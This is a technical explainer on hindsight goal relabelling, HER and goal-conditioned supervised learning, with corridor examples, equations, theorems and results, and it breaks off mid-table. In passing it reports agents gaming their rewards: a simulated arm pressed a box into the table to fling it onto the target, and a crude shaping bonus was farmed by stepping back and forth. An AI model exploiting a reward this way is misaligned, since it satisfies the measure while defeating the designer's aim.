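# Hindsight goal relabelling and goal-conditioned supervised learning: how agents learn from their own attempts, and how bias enters

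## Learning to reach goals when almost every attempt fails

Hindsight goal relabelling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a game character or any program that acts) learns by trial and error. It applies when the task is to reach a goal, such as a position on a map or a target spot for an object on a table. An agent that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, and the technique rewrites the record of the attempt as though that place had been the goal, which turns the failed attempt into an example of how to get there. Hindsight experience replay (HER), from 2017, uses the rewritten attempts in ordinary reinforcement learning. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), from 2019, drops the reward and trains the agent to imitate them. Both methods let the agent learn a great deal from failure, but both can go wrong because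 the agent's own behaviour supplies the data.

### A corridor

An agent starts on cell 0 of a corridor of 21 cells, numbered from −10 at the left end to 10 at the right. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the number of the agent's cell. An *action* is a move the agent can make, here left or right. The *horizon* is the maximum number of steps in one attempt, here ten, though the attempt ends early if the agent reaches its goal. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt: cell 0, right, cell 1, right, cell 2, left, cell 1, and so on.

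A *goal* is a state that the agent should reach, such as cell 10. The *commanded goal* is the one the agent had before the attempt began. A *relabelled goal* is a state that the trajectory reached, recorded afterwards as if it had been the goal. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written π(a|s,g), gives the probability that the agent takes each action a in state s when the goal is g. In the corridor, a good policy puts nearly all its probability on "right" when the goal has a higher number than the current cell, and on "left" when it has a lower one.

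After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number it is trained to maximize over time. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 otherwise. The *discount*, a factor γ between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less with every step of delay. The *Q-value* Q(s,a,g) is the expected discounted future reward after taking action a in state s for goal g. If γ = 0.9, the goal is cell 10, and the agent heads straight for the goal after its first move, then stepping right from cell 9 has a Q-value of 1 and stepping right from cell 8 has a Q-value of 0.9. Stepping left from cell 9 has a Q-value of 0.81, because the agent then needs two more steps to reach the goal. Once the Q-values are right, the agent can walk the corridor well by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

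Many methods keep past trajectories in a *replay buffer*, a store of training examples. Most of that data comes from older versions of the policy or from attempts at other goals, so using it requires *off-policy learning*, which means learning about one policy from data that a different policy collected. For example, an agent that wandered left has still recorded where each step leads, which helps to estimate how much reward walking right would earn. *Behavioural cloning* is a simpler way to use recorded data. It uses supervised learning to make the recorded actions more likely in the states where they occurred. If a person steered the agent from cell 0 to cell 10, cloning would raise the probability of "right" on every cell along the way. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), who introduced GCSL in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, describe cloning as much more stable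 than reinforcement learning but dependent on someone to provide the demonstrations.

### What a sparse reward teaches at first

A reward given only for success is called a *sparse reward*. It is easy to specify, because the designer only has to define success. But an untrained agent moves more or less at random. To end on cell 10 within ten steps, it must choose "right" ten times in a row, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With a goal twenty cells away and twenty steps to reach it, the probability falls to 1 in 1,048,576.

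The failed attempts contribute nothing, and the arithmetic of Q-learning, the standard method for estimating Q-values, makes this plain. After a step from s to s′ the method applies the update

Q(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,g) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b,g) ]

where r is the reward, α is a learning rate and b ranges over the actions available next. Start every Q-value at zero. In a failed attempt every r is zero and every Q-value on the right-hand side is zero, so the result is zero too. After a thousand failures the table of values is exactly what it was before the agent moved. Even the lucky attempt, with updates applied in the order of its steps, changes only one entry: the value of stepping right from cell 9. Later updates have to carry the news back along the corridor a cell at a time.

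*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger version of the problem. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is another string chosen at random. The reward is −1 at every step until the strings match. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, solved the task only up to 13 bits. At 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible strings, and Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that more varied exploration would not solve the problem, because no practical amount of it could cover them.

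### Rewards built from distance

The natural fix is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal, which researchers call *reward shaping*. In a straight corridor, minus the distance to the goal works well as a reward. It works poorly if the right half of the corridor bends into a U around a wall, with cells 0 to 4 along one side, cell 5 at the bend, and cells 6 to 10 running back along the other side. The goal is then two cell-widths from the start, measured straight through the wall. Along the only open route, that distance grows from 2 to about 4.5 before it shrinks, so each of the first four correct steps lowers the reward. An attempt that ends where it began scores better than one that gets halfway round, and the agent must get past cell 8 to score better than it would by staying at the start. Staying near the start is therefore a *local optimum*, meaning that small changes in behaviour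 lower the reward even though a much better behaviour exists.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Keeping Your Distance*. They trained an agent in a two-dimensional maze with a distance reward and PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The agent settled into a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any run. An agent trained with HER and a sparse reward reached it in only one run of five. Relabelling was not enough, apparently because the places the agent reached were too unlike the places it had to reach.

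A reward based on distance along the open route avoids the trap in principle. In maze experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, a shortest-path reward did better overall than a straight-line reward, whose success depended heavily on the layout. But Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that computing the shortest path to the goal is the same as solving the navigation problem. A designer who can supply that reward therefore has little need for the agent to learn.

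In the most careful comparison, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) fixed their conditions and statistical tests before running anything. They used a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from s to s′, where Φ rates how close a state is to the goal. Over a whole attempt, these added rewards largely cancel, so their total barely depends on the route. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single gap in a strip of lava, seeing only a window of 7 × 7 cells. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards early and lasting success, the sparse reward averaged 0.56 and shortest-path shaping 0.84. Straight-line shaping averaged 0.45, which was not statistically distinguishable from the sparse reward with ten runs per condition. With straight-line shaping, the agent also entered the lava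 in 53% of early training attempts, against 23% with the sparse reward.

Shaping had little to add in their second task, which replaced the lava with an ordinary wall, because the sparse reward already did well there. With a narrower 5 × 5 view, the straight-line version slowed learning (0.82 against 0.94). Three of the ten shortest-path runs with that view never learned and went round in loops, for reasons that Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not establish. A cruder bonus, which rewarded each step towards the goal with no penalty for stepping away, failed in all 20 runs, since an agent can keep collecting it by stepping back and forth.

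The same difficulty arises outside mazes. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using several simple distance-based rewards, and it learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it clumsily earned a lower reward than leaving it alone. A good shaped reward exists for each of these problems, but finding it can take about as much knowledge as writing the behaviour by hand.

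### One attempt, many goals

Relabelling keeps the reward sparse but lets the agent learn more from each attempt. It works because the commanded goal influences which actions the agent chooses, but not how the world responds to them. A step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 whether the agent was heading for cell 10 or cell −6. The probability of the next state, p(s′|s,a), does not depend on the goal g. A step recorded while pursuing one goal is therefore valid evidence about how to reach any other.

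Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give the example of someone who walks to the supermarket and may pass the dentist and a road that leads to the gym. That walk is a successful example for reaching the dentist, a useful but incomplete one for the gym, and an example of how not to get to the office. In the corridor, an attempt at cell 10 with seven steps right and three left ends on cell 4. It earns no reward for cell 10, but it does earn one when cell 4 is treated as the goal, so the Q-learning update finally has a nonzero reward to work with.

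The idea goes back to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which introduced DG learning, a relative of Q-learning for agents whose goal keeps changing. Q-learning estimates future reward, whereas DG learning estimates DG(s,a,g), the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the update. After a step from s to s′, the estimate moves towards 1 plus the smallest estimate available from s′. The goal does not affect the step itself and is, as Kaelbling put it, "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes", so the agent can apply the update for every goal at once. One move in the corridor then revises the estimates for all 21 cells. This does not speed up learning about the current goal, but it helps the agent learn about the others, and Kaelbling found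 that the method learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that Q-learning needed. The method was conjectured, but not proved, to converge.

Q-learning does have this guarantee. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) note in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* that the values for all goals converge to the correct ones if they are stored in a table, the learning rates are suitable and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also measured how much learning about extra goals helps in a small two-room world, which the agent saw as an image. Each of the 5,728 possible images could serve as a goal. Agents that updated their values for many goals from each step mastered all the goals after about 3 million steps. A similar agent with the same network and number of updates, which learned only about the goal it was pursuing, mastered hardly any.

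The computation needed to update every goal grows in proportion to the number of goals. Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018), in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, dealt with this by having one network produce the values for all locations together. Matthews and colleagues extended the approach to arbitrary finite sets of goals; with 512 goals, relabelling one goal at a time ran 264 times slower than their network. Most work instead relabelled with one or a few goals that the agent did reach, which takes less computation. HER does this, and Matthews and colleagues describe it as the standard choice when the reward is simply success or failure.

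### What "without a reward function" can mean

Kaelbling wrote that DG learning has no reinforcement function, and descriptions of later methods often make similar claims. Such a claim can mean that training uses no reward at all, that a program computes the reward by testing whether the state equals the goal, or that the agent learns a measure of closeness from its own experience. DG learning fits the second meaning, since its step count is zero exactly when the state equals the goal.

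HER also relies on an equality test, which it reapplies for each relabelled goal to recompute the reward. GCSL uses no reward in training, because it clones the actions of relabelled trajectories. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) proposes GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), which adds a learned measure of closeness to judge how far an attempt ended from its commanded goal.

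An equality test is hard to apply to positions measured as real numbers, because two of them are almost never exactly equal. The robot-arm experiments therefore counted a push as successful if the box stopped within 7 centimetres of the target. That tolerance is again a hand-designed distance, though a mild one. Relabelling can avoid it during training. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State (2019)* replaces the goal in some recorded steps with the observation that came next, so the two match by construction and the test gives a reward. The test still cannot distinguish a near miss from a distant one. A fixed distance can, but Zhang and colleagues object that it brings back the reward design that self-imitation was meant to avoid. It also misleads when the agent perceives its surroundings through a laser range-finder, because the difference between two sets of readings is a poor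 guide to how far apart the places are.

GCSL avoids these choices in its training rule, but it assumes more than Kaelbling did. Kaelbling relied on the observation that the world responds in the same way whatever the goal, which is a fact about single steps. GCSL also treats the actions in a trajectory as good choices for reaching wherever the trajectory went, although the agent chose them for another goal, and perhaps badly. From here on, "bias" refers to three faults in learning from relabelled data: crediting an action for an outcome that luck produced, pulling the policy towards actions that are common in the pooled data whatever the goal, and letting the agent's early habits reinforce themselves.

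## Hindsight experience replay, step by step

HER keeps the sparse reward and Q-learning from the previous section, but its replay buffer also stores copies of each recorded step in which the original goal is replaced with one the agent did reach.

### The algorithm

In the version that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, training repeats five steps:

1. The agent receives a commanded goal and a starting state, and acts until the attempt ends. It explores by sometimes departing from its policy. In the robot-arm experiments it took a random action 20% of the time and added a little noise to its other actions.
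2. The program stores every *transition* (a state, an action and the state that followed) with the commanded goal and the reward for that goal.
3. For each transition, the program picks one or more relabelled goals.
4. It recomputes the reward that the transition would have earned under each relabelled goal, and stores a copy with the new goal and reward. The states and the action stay the same.
5. It draws random batches from the buffer, which mix commanded and relabelled goals, and updates the Q-values.

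The last step can use any off-policy method. It has to be off-policy because an agent told to reach the relabelled goal might have acted differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the deep Q-network described earlier for the bit-flipping task. A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so a program can't compare all their Q-values. For the arm, they used DDPG, which trains a *critic* network to estimate Q-values and an *actor* network to output actions with high estimated Q-values.

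They compared four ways of picking relabelled goals in step 3:

- "Final" uses the last state of the attempt.
- "Future" draws k states at random from those that came after the transition in the same attempt.
- "Episode" draws k states at random from the whole attempt, including earlier ones.
- "Random" draws k states at random from everything the agent has encountered in training.

For each transition, the buffer stores the original and k relabelled copies, so with k = 4, one entry in five keeps its commanded goal.

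### A failed attempt in the corridor

Suppose the commanded goal is cell 10 and the agent passes through cells 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. All ten transitions have a reward of 0. The "final" strategy copies them with cell 4 as the goal. The first nine copies still have a reward of 0, but the last one, the step from cell 3 to cell 4, has a reward of 1.

The "future" strategy yields more rewards from the same attempt. These are the possible goals for the last three transitions and the reward under each. A dash means the goal is unavailable because the agent did not reach it after that step began.

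| Transition | Goal 10 (commanded) | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, from 2 to 3 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Right, from 3 to 4 | 0 | – | – | 1 |

With k = 4 the program makes four draws for each transition, repeats allowed, so the ten transitions become 50 entries.

With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and every Q-value starting at zero, the agent replays the three transitions for goal 4 from last to first. The value of stepping right from cell 3 rises to 0.5. The value of stepping right from cell 2 then rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and from cell 1 to about 0.10, so the agent has begun to learn the way to cell 4 from a failed attempt to reach cell 10.

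HER also stores the attempt's step left from cell 1 with goal 4. The update values this step using the reward that the best action from cell 0 would bring, whatever the agent did there. Once the values settle, stepping left from cell 1 is worth 0.66 for goal 4 and stepping right is worth 0.81, so the agent goes right. GCSL clones the recorded actions without making this comparison.

HER uses one network that takes both the state and the goal as input, so what it learns about cell 4 can carry over to cell 10. This would not happen if the program kept a separate table of values for each goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that with a shared network, an agent can learn to reach a goal it has never observed in training.

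### The first experiments

On the bit-flipping task, a deep Q-network with HER solved strings of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. There are about 1.1 quadrillion strings of 50 bits, so the agent encountered almost none of them in training. The task suits a network that generalizes, though, because the right move is always to flip a bit that differs from the goal.

The robot-arm tasks were a harder test. A simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper had 50 steps for each attempt. The reward was −1 for every step where the object was away from its target and 0 otherwise. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, the target was out of the arm's reach, so the arm had to hit a puck hard enough for it to slide and stop within 20 centimetres of the target. In the pick-and-place task, the target was in the air.

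DDPG alone learned none of the three tasks. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions, it made some progress on sliding only. With HER, it learned all three almost perfectly. The setup gave the agent some help, however, as half of the training attempts at pick-and-place began with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues also added a penalty to the pushing task, because the agent had learned to press the box into the simulated table so that the contact forces threw it out onto the target.

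The choice of relabelled goals mattered most for sliding, where only "future" came close to perfect. On the other two tasks, every strategy except "random" did well at any k. "Future" with k = 4 or 8 worked best overall. Performance fell when k exceeded 8, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the shrinking share of buffer entries that kept the commanded goal (one in nine at k = 8). HER also helped when every attempt had the same commanded goal, though the agent learned faster when the goals varied.

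The same arm learned nothing from distance-based rewards, as the previous section described. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the shaped reward was too different from the real aim, which was only to have the object near the target at the end. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning (2018)* introduced a standard set of simulated arm and hand tasks, on which DDPG with HER did learn from distance-based rewards but did better with sparse ones. The paper's explanation is that the critic's task is simpler when it only has to separate success from failure, and that a distance reward pushes the policy towards one particular strategy. Without HER, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from.

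Finally, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, with a camera to locate the box. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact positions and was not robust to small errors in the camera's estimate. After retraining with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in 5 of 5. This was a limited test of real-world control because the camera located the box only at the start, after which the policy acted inside the simulator and the physical arm copied the simulated arm's movements.

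### Why the goals get harder on their own

A *curriculum* is a sequence of training tasks that runs from easy to hard. Designers usually write one by hand, but HER produces one automatically. In the corridor, 89% of random ten-step attempts end within four cells of the start, so most of the first relabelled goals are close by. As the agent learns to reach them, its attempts at cell 10 end further to the right, and the cells where they end become the next relabelled goals.

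This progression stops if the agent never reaches the next kind of outcome by chance. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, ran pick-and-place without the helpful start, and HER always failed. Random movements almost never grasp a box, so relabelling has almost no examples of a lifted box. HER also scored 0% at stacking two or three blocks. Adding 100 human demonstrations to the training raised success to 99% on both tasks. Cloning the demonstrations without reinforcement learning gave 65% for two blocks and 1% for three.

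Andrychowicz and colleagues later found a remedy that doesn't need demonstrations. They could drop the helpful start if some commanded goals were on the table and others in the air. The easier goals on the table presumably led the arm to handle the box.

A smaller problem is that goals relabelled from old attempts stay as easy as they were when the agent recorded those attempts. Model-based relabelling addresses this by training a second network to predict how the world responds to actions. *MHER* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) ran the current policy for five imagined steps from a recorded state and used the imagined states as goals. Its agent learned faster than HER on five simple tasks. *MapGo* (2021) combined a similar idea with training on imagined trajectories, and that training brought most of the benefit. Its simulated four-legged robot reached 95% success when the best rival method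 was at about 40%, but the approach did poorly at pushing objects, where contact changes the motion abruptly and made the predictions inaccurate.

### What HER still requires

HER needs the goal test described earlier and, to identify what the agent achieved, a map from each state to a goal that the state satisfies. For the robot arm, the map returns the object's position and ignores the arm. If only the object's horizontal position matters, the map also drops the vertical position.

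The third requirement is a stable Q-value learner. Each update moves an estimate towards a target that contains another of the network's own estimates, so errors can compound. Andrychowicz and colleagues computed the targets with a slower-changing copy of the network and clipped them to the range of possible values, which is −50 to 0 for a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.98. When Matthews and colleagues trained on all goals at once, their Q-values often diverged until the researchers bounded the estimates. Even a stable learner can overestimate actions that succeeded by luck, a problem covered in a later section.

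### Using visited goals to guide the policy

HER remains a common baseline for newer methods, including GCSL-NF. One of these methods keeps HER's Q-learning and gets more from the same attempts. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, point out that a relabelled trajectory shows which actions led to the goals it reached, but suggests no action for a goal that the agent has yet to reach. They add two *regularisers*, terms in the training objective that keep the policy close to some reference behaviour. The policy is trained to maximize the average of

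Q(s,a,g) + α log π(a′|s,g′) − β D( π_prior(·|s,g) ‖ π(·|s,g) )

where a is an action from the current policy, a′ is the recorded action, g is the commanded goal and g′ is a relabelled one. The first term is the usual aim of reinforcement learning. The second is behavioural cloning on relabelled data. The third penalizes the policy for departing from a *prior*, with D measuring the difference between two sets of probabilities. To build the prior, the program takes several goals that the trajectory visited, asks a slightly older copy of the policy how it would act for each, and averages the answers. Lei and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.2.

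In the corridor attempt above, the agent on cell 2 still had cells 3 and 4 ahead of it. Reaching either takes a step right, so the prior also favours "right" for goal 10, although the agent has never been there, because an action that leads to one place may also lead to any goal reachable from that place. Such an action can still be a poor choice. Every cell in the corridor is reachable from every other, so an attempt that drifted to cell −4 would produce a prior that favours "left" for goal 10, and the Q-value term would have to outweigh it. Lei and colleagues prove that their prior covers every action that cloning would suggest, and possibly more, but the extra actions can include bad ones.

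In practice the gains were large. Lei and colleagues built GCHR on SAC, an off-policy method similar to DDPG, so SAC with HER is the closest comparison. These are average success rates over five runs on simulated tasks:

| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm: push an object | 10.2% | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Arm: pick and place | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
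| Hand: reach with the fingertips | 23.4% | 17.6% | 75.5% |

The figures for pushing probably come from partway through training, because Lei and colleagues also report 99.5% for GCHR on that task after training. HER had already learned a similar pushing task almost perfectly in 2017, so the table is better evidence that GCHR learns faster than that it performs better in the end. GCHR needed about 4,000 training samples to reach 45% success at pushing, while DDPG with HER needed more than 6,000. The prior contributed more to the gains than cloning did. On the hardest tasks, rotating a block in the hand about several axes, GCHR's success rate was lower and varied more between runs.

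### When one state satisfies many goals

HER's usual form assumes that the reward is simply success or failure and that each state achieves exactly one goal. In May 2026 Matthews and colleagues tested what happens when the second assumption fails. They adapted Craftax, a game of survival and exploration that generates a new world for every attempt, and defined goals such as carrying five pieces of wood, standing beside a furnace or reaching a certain dungeon level. A single state can satisfy many of these goals, so HER has to choose among them. The best variant they tested stored one copy with a goal the agent had achieved and another with a random goal.

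Their own method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), avoids the choice by using an all-goals network, which takes only the state as input and outputs a Q-value for every combination of action and goal. With 512 goals, LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about a single goal. But the network must divide its capacity among all the goals even when the agent is pursuing only one, and LEO often did worse than simpler methods on easy goals.

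Dual LEO therefore adds an ordinary goal-conditioned network, trained on the same data. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two sets of Q-values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. This helps with collecting coal, which the ordinary network never learned to do on its own. LEO learned early on to collect coal occasionally, and those successes gave the other network examples to learn from. After a billion steps in the full game, the weighted-average version collected coal in 57% of attempts.

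In the full game, with its 512 goals, HER did only slightly better than the same algorithm without relabelling. LEO did much better, and Dual LEO did better still. But HER beat LEO in a simpler version with 136 goals, where a single state can also satisfy many goals. HER can therefore do well even when the one-goal assumption is broken, and the number and difficulty of the goals seem to matter more. A further experiment supports this. As Matthews and colleagues enlarged the set of goals in the full game, an agent that learned only about its commanded goal got steadily worse, while LEO's performance levelled off beyond about 150 goals.

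Matthews and colleagues also tested LEO on mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, where each position is a single goal, as HER assumes. LEO did best in the smaller maze and about as well as HER in the larger one. LEO needs a finite list of goals, so they laid a grid over the floor and moved each goal to the nearest grid point. They expect this to fail for goals that take many numbers to describe, because the grid would need far too many points.

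## Goal-conditioned supervised learning, step by step

GCSL avoids the instability of Q-value learning by imitating the relabelled attempts. The network only has to learn to predict which action the agent took, given its state and the goal it later reached.

### The algorithm

In its full form, the GCSL policy is π(a|s,g,h), where h is the number of steps the agent has left. Ghosh and colleagues train it by repeating four steps:

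1. Draw a commanded goal g from p(g), a fixed distribution over the goals the agent should learn to reach.
2. Run the current policy for T steps with that goal.
3. Pair each action with every state that came later in the attempt, and record that state as the action's goal.
4. Train the policy on all the examples collected so far, old and new, to make the recorded actions more likely.

The third step turns a trajectory τ into the set of examples

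D_τ = { (s_t, a_t, s_{t+h}, h) : t > 0, h > 0, t + h ≤ T }

In each example, a_t is the action to take in state s_t when the goal is s_{t+h} and h steps are left. The fourth step maximizes the average of log π(a|s,g,h) over these examples, which is behavioural cloning with the goal and the number of steps left as extra inputs.

Each pair of an earlier and a later state gives one example. An attempt of 50 time steps, each with one state and one action, therefore gives (50 choose 2) = 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 examples. The ten-step corridor attempt from the previous section has 11 states, which gives 55 examples. One of them is (cell 1, left, cell 4, 5), because the agent stepped left from cell 1 and was on cell 4 five steps later.

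None of the 55 examples includes cell 10, the commanded goal. Unlike HER, GCSL uses the commanded goal only to choose actions during the attempt. Zhang and colleagues call this GCSL's central limitation, because the agent never learns that its actions were a poor way to reach cell 10.

In practice, the program stores whole trajectories and draws examples from them during training by picking a trajectory, a step and a later step at random. Most of these examples have nearby goals, because a trajectory of 50 states has 49 pairs of neighbours but only one pair that spans its whole length. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) measured the distances between start and goal in three environments and also found that short distances were more common.

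With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cloning produces a policy that gives each action in state s a probability equal to the share of recorded visits in which the agent took it, counting only visits that led to g exactly h steps later. Suppose an untrained agent in the corridor moves at random. It can get from cell 1 to cell 4 in exactly five steps in five ways, each made of four steps right and one step left. One of the five begins with the step left, so after cloning, an agent on cell 1 with five steps remaining and cell 4 as its goal steps left 20% of the time.

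### Arriving on time and arriving quickly

Whether that step left is a mistake depends on what counts as success. GCSL aims to maximize

J(π) = E_{g∼p(g)} [ P(s_T = g) ]

which is the probability that an agent following π is at its commanded goal at the last step, averaged over goals. Passing through the goal earlier earns nothing, so an attempt no longer ends when the agent first gets there.

Under this definition, if the environment has no randomness, every trajectory is an optimal demonstration of how to reach its own final state. Repeating the same actions from the same start leads to the same state at the same time with probability 1, and no policy can do better. The same holds for any stretch of the trajectory and the state at its end. The cloned policy sometimes steps left from cell 1, but it still always reaches cell 4 on time, because that step puts the agent on cell 0 with four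 steps remaining, and every recorded route from there to cell 4 goes right four times.

The argument fails when speed matters. The recorded attempt took ten steps to get from cell 0 to cell 4, when four were enough. If the agent clones the random attempts and again has ten steps, it goes straight to cell 4 only one time in six, since 20 of the 120 possible routes begin with four steps right. HER does not have this problem, because its discount gives shorter routes a higher value.

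A user who knows that four steps are enough can set h to 4, and the policy will then go straight to the goal. But Ghosh and colleagues left h out of the policy in their main experiments, so it learned one set of action probabilities from both direct and roundabout routes. This causes little harm in the corridor. About 82% of the random agent's examples that start on cell 1 and have cell 4 as their goal are steps right, so an agent that always takes the most likely action takes the short route. If most of the recorded arrivals had taken a detour, the agent would take it too.

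Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that GCSL could in theory learn roundabout routes. In their tests, it learned fairly direct routes, though not always the shortest. They suggest the routes were fairly direct because the network shares its parameters across all values of h, which makes its behaviour more consistent over time. They also defend the objective, arguing that it favours a safe route over a shorter one that might fail.

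Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, point out that when an agent should reach its goal in as few steps as possible, a relabelled action is sure to be optimal only if the goal is the state immediately after it. The action is often a poor choice for reaching later states. In their experiments with relabelled data, Q-learning outperformed cloning, and adding cloning to Q-learning made it worse. Cloning helped only when they restricted it to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal according to its own Q-values. Hejna, Gao and Sadigh (2023), in *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data*, keep supervised learning but estimate how many steps separate each pair of states, and give more weight to actions that reduce the number of steps left to the goal.

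### The lower bound

Ghosh and colleagues proved two theorems that connect cloning to the probability of reaching the goal. For the first, they simplify GCSL by relabelling only with the final state of each trajectory and assuming that a single behaviour policy, which they write π_old, collected all the data. The cloning objective is then

J_GCSL(π) = E_{τ∼π_old} [ Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, s_T, T − t) ]

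and the theorem is

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

The new policy's success rate is at least its cloning score, minus a penalty for differing from the policy that collected the data, plus a constant. That difference, α, is the largest *total variation distance* between π and π_old over all states, goals and remaining steps. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. The constant C contains the terms that don't depend on π, such as the probabilities of the environment's responses to each action.

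The proof starts from a score that counts only the attempts that reached their commanded goal. An earlier result about small policy changes shows that J(π) is at least this score minus the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues then add the relabelled failures to the score. Each one contributes the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so adding them cannot raise the score, and the result is still a lower bound on J(π). They show that this step does not loosen the bound if the agent never misses, or if its misses look just like its successes. The first condition does not hold early in training, when almost every attempt misses.

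The bound gives little information about how good the policy is. J lies between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't give a value for C. The penalty also grows quickly with T. When T = 50, the factor 4T(T − 1) is 9,800, so a policy that differs from π_old by 0.01 has a penalty of 9,800 × 0.01² = 0.98, nearly the whole range of J. The penalty disappears only if successive policies become more and more alike. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, object that this amounts to assuming the policies converge, which is difficult to prove.

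A rising lower bound also does not guarantee a better policy, as a later section on pooled data explains. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states, two actions and a single step. Each action leads to its own state with probability 0.6 and to the other state with probability 0.4, and the two states are equally common as goals. The best policy always picks the action that matches the goal and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose GCSL starts from this policy. Among the attempts that ended in a given state, only 60% used the matching action, so after one round of cloning the policy picks that action only 60% of the time and its success rate falls to 52%. More rounds or more data do not restore the original rate. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imitating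 Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that in other environments performance can fall with every round.

*Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* (2022) tightens the bound for a related objective by giving less weight to goals further ahead in the trajectory. The weighted methods in a later section build on this idea.

### The guarantee for deterministic environments

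The second theorem is stronger but applies only where each action in a given state always has the same result. It also requires the behaviour policy to have *full support*, meaning that it gives every action some chance in every situation. Let π* be the policy with the highest possible J, and π̃* the policy with the highest possible J_GCSL. If the total variation distance between π and π̃* is at most ε for every state, goal and number of remaining steps, then

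J(π*) − J(π) < εT

So perfect cloning gives an optimal policy, and imperfect cloning loses at most ε per step. At each step, the learned policy and the perfect clone choose different actions with probability at most ε, so over T steps the chance that they ever differ is at most εT. If they never differ, they follow the same path, because nothing in the environment is random.

The corridor shows why the perfect clone is optimal. Random ten-step attempts rarely reach cell 10, but every attempt that does consists of ten steps to the right. The clone therefore puts all its probability on "right" when the goal is cell 10. One round of cloning is enough if the data contain such an attempt.

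That proviso matters because full support guarantees only that a successful attempt will eventually occur, which can take a very long time for a distant goal. Repeating the cycle of collecting and cloning helps because a partly trained agent produces these rare successes sooner, but the theorem does not cover how much sooner.

The accuracy requirement is also demanding. With T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the success rate could still be 50 percentage points below the best possible. Also, ε is the maximum error over all situations, whereas training reduces the average error over situations in the data. A network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong in a state the agent has rarely visited.

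The theorem does not cover almost deterministic environments, which are common. The 2025 analysis by Štrupl and colleagues partly fills this gap for a family of methods that includes GCSL, assuming finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and no neural network. It shows that after any fixed number of rounds, the policy is close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. Whether this holds in the limit of infinitely many rounds is still open in general. They proved it only under extra conditions, such as a single best action in every relevant situation, or for a version that mixes some random action into each new policy.

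### The original experiments

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks. Each attempt lasted 50 steps, and each method had five training runs (called *seeds*). They compared GCSL with two reinforcement learning methods, TD3-HER and PPO. TD3-HER combines HER with TD3, an improved version of the DDPG algorithm described earlier. PPO, the method from the maze experiment with a distance reward, can learn only from its latest attempts, so it could not use relabelling. It received a reward for ending within a set distance of the goal. They measured performance by the distance from the goal at the last step.

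| Task | What the agent must do | How GCSL compared |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Move to a point in one of four connected rooms | At least as good as the better rival |
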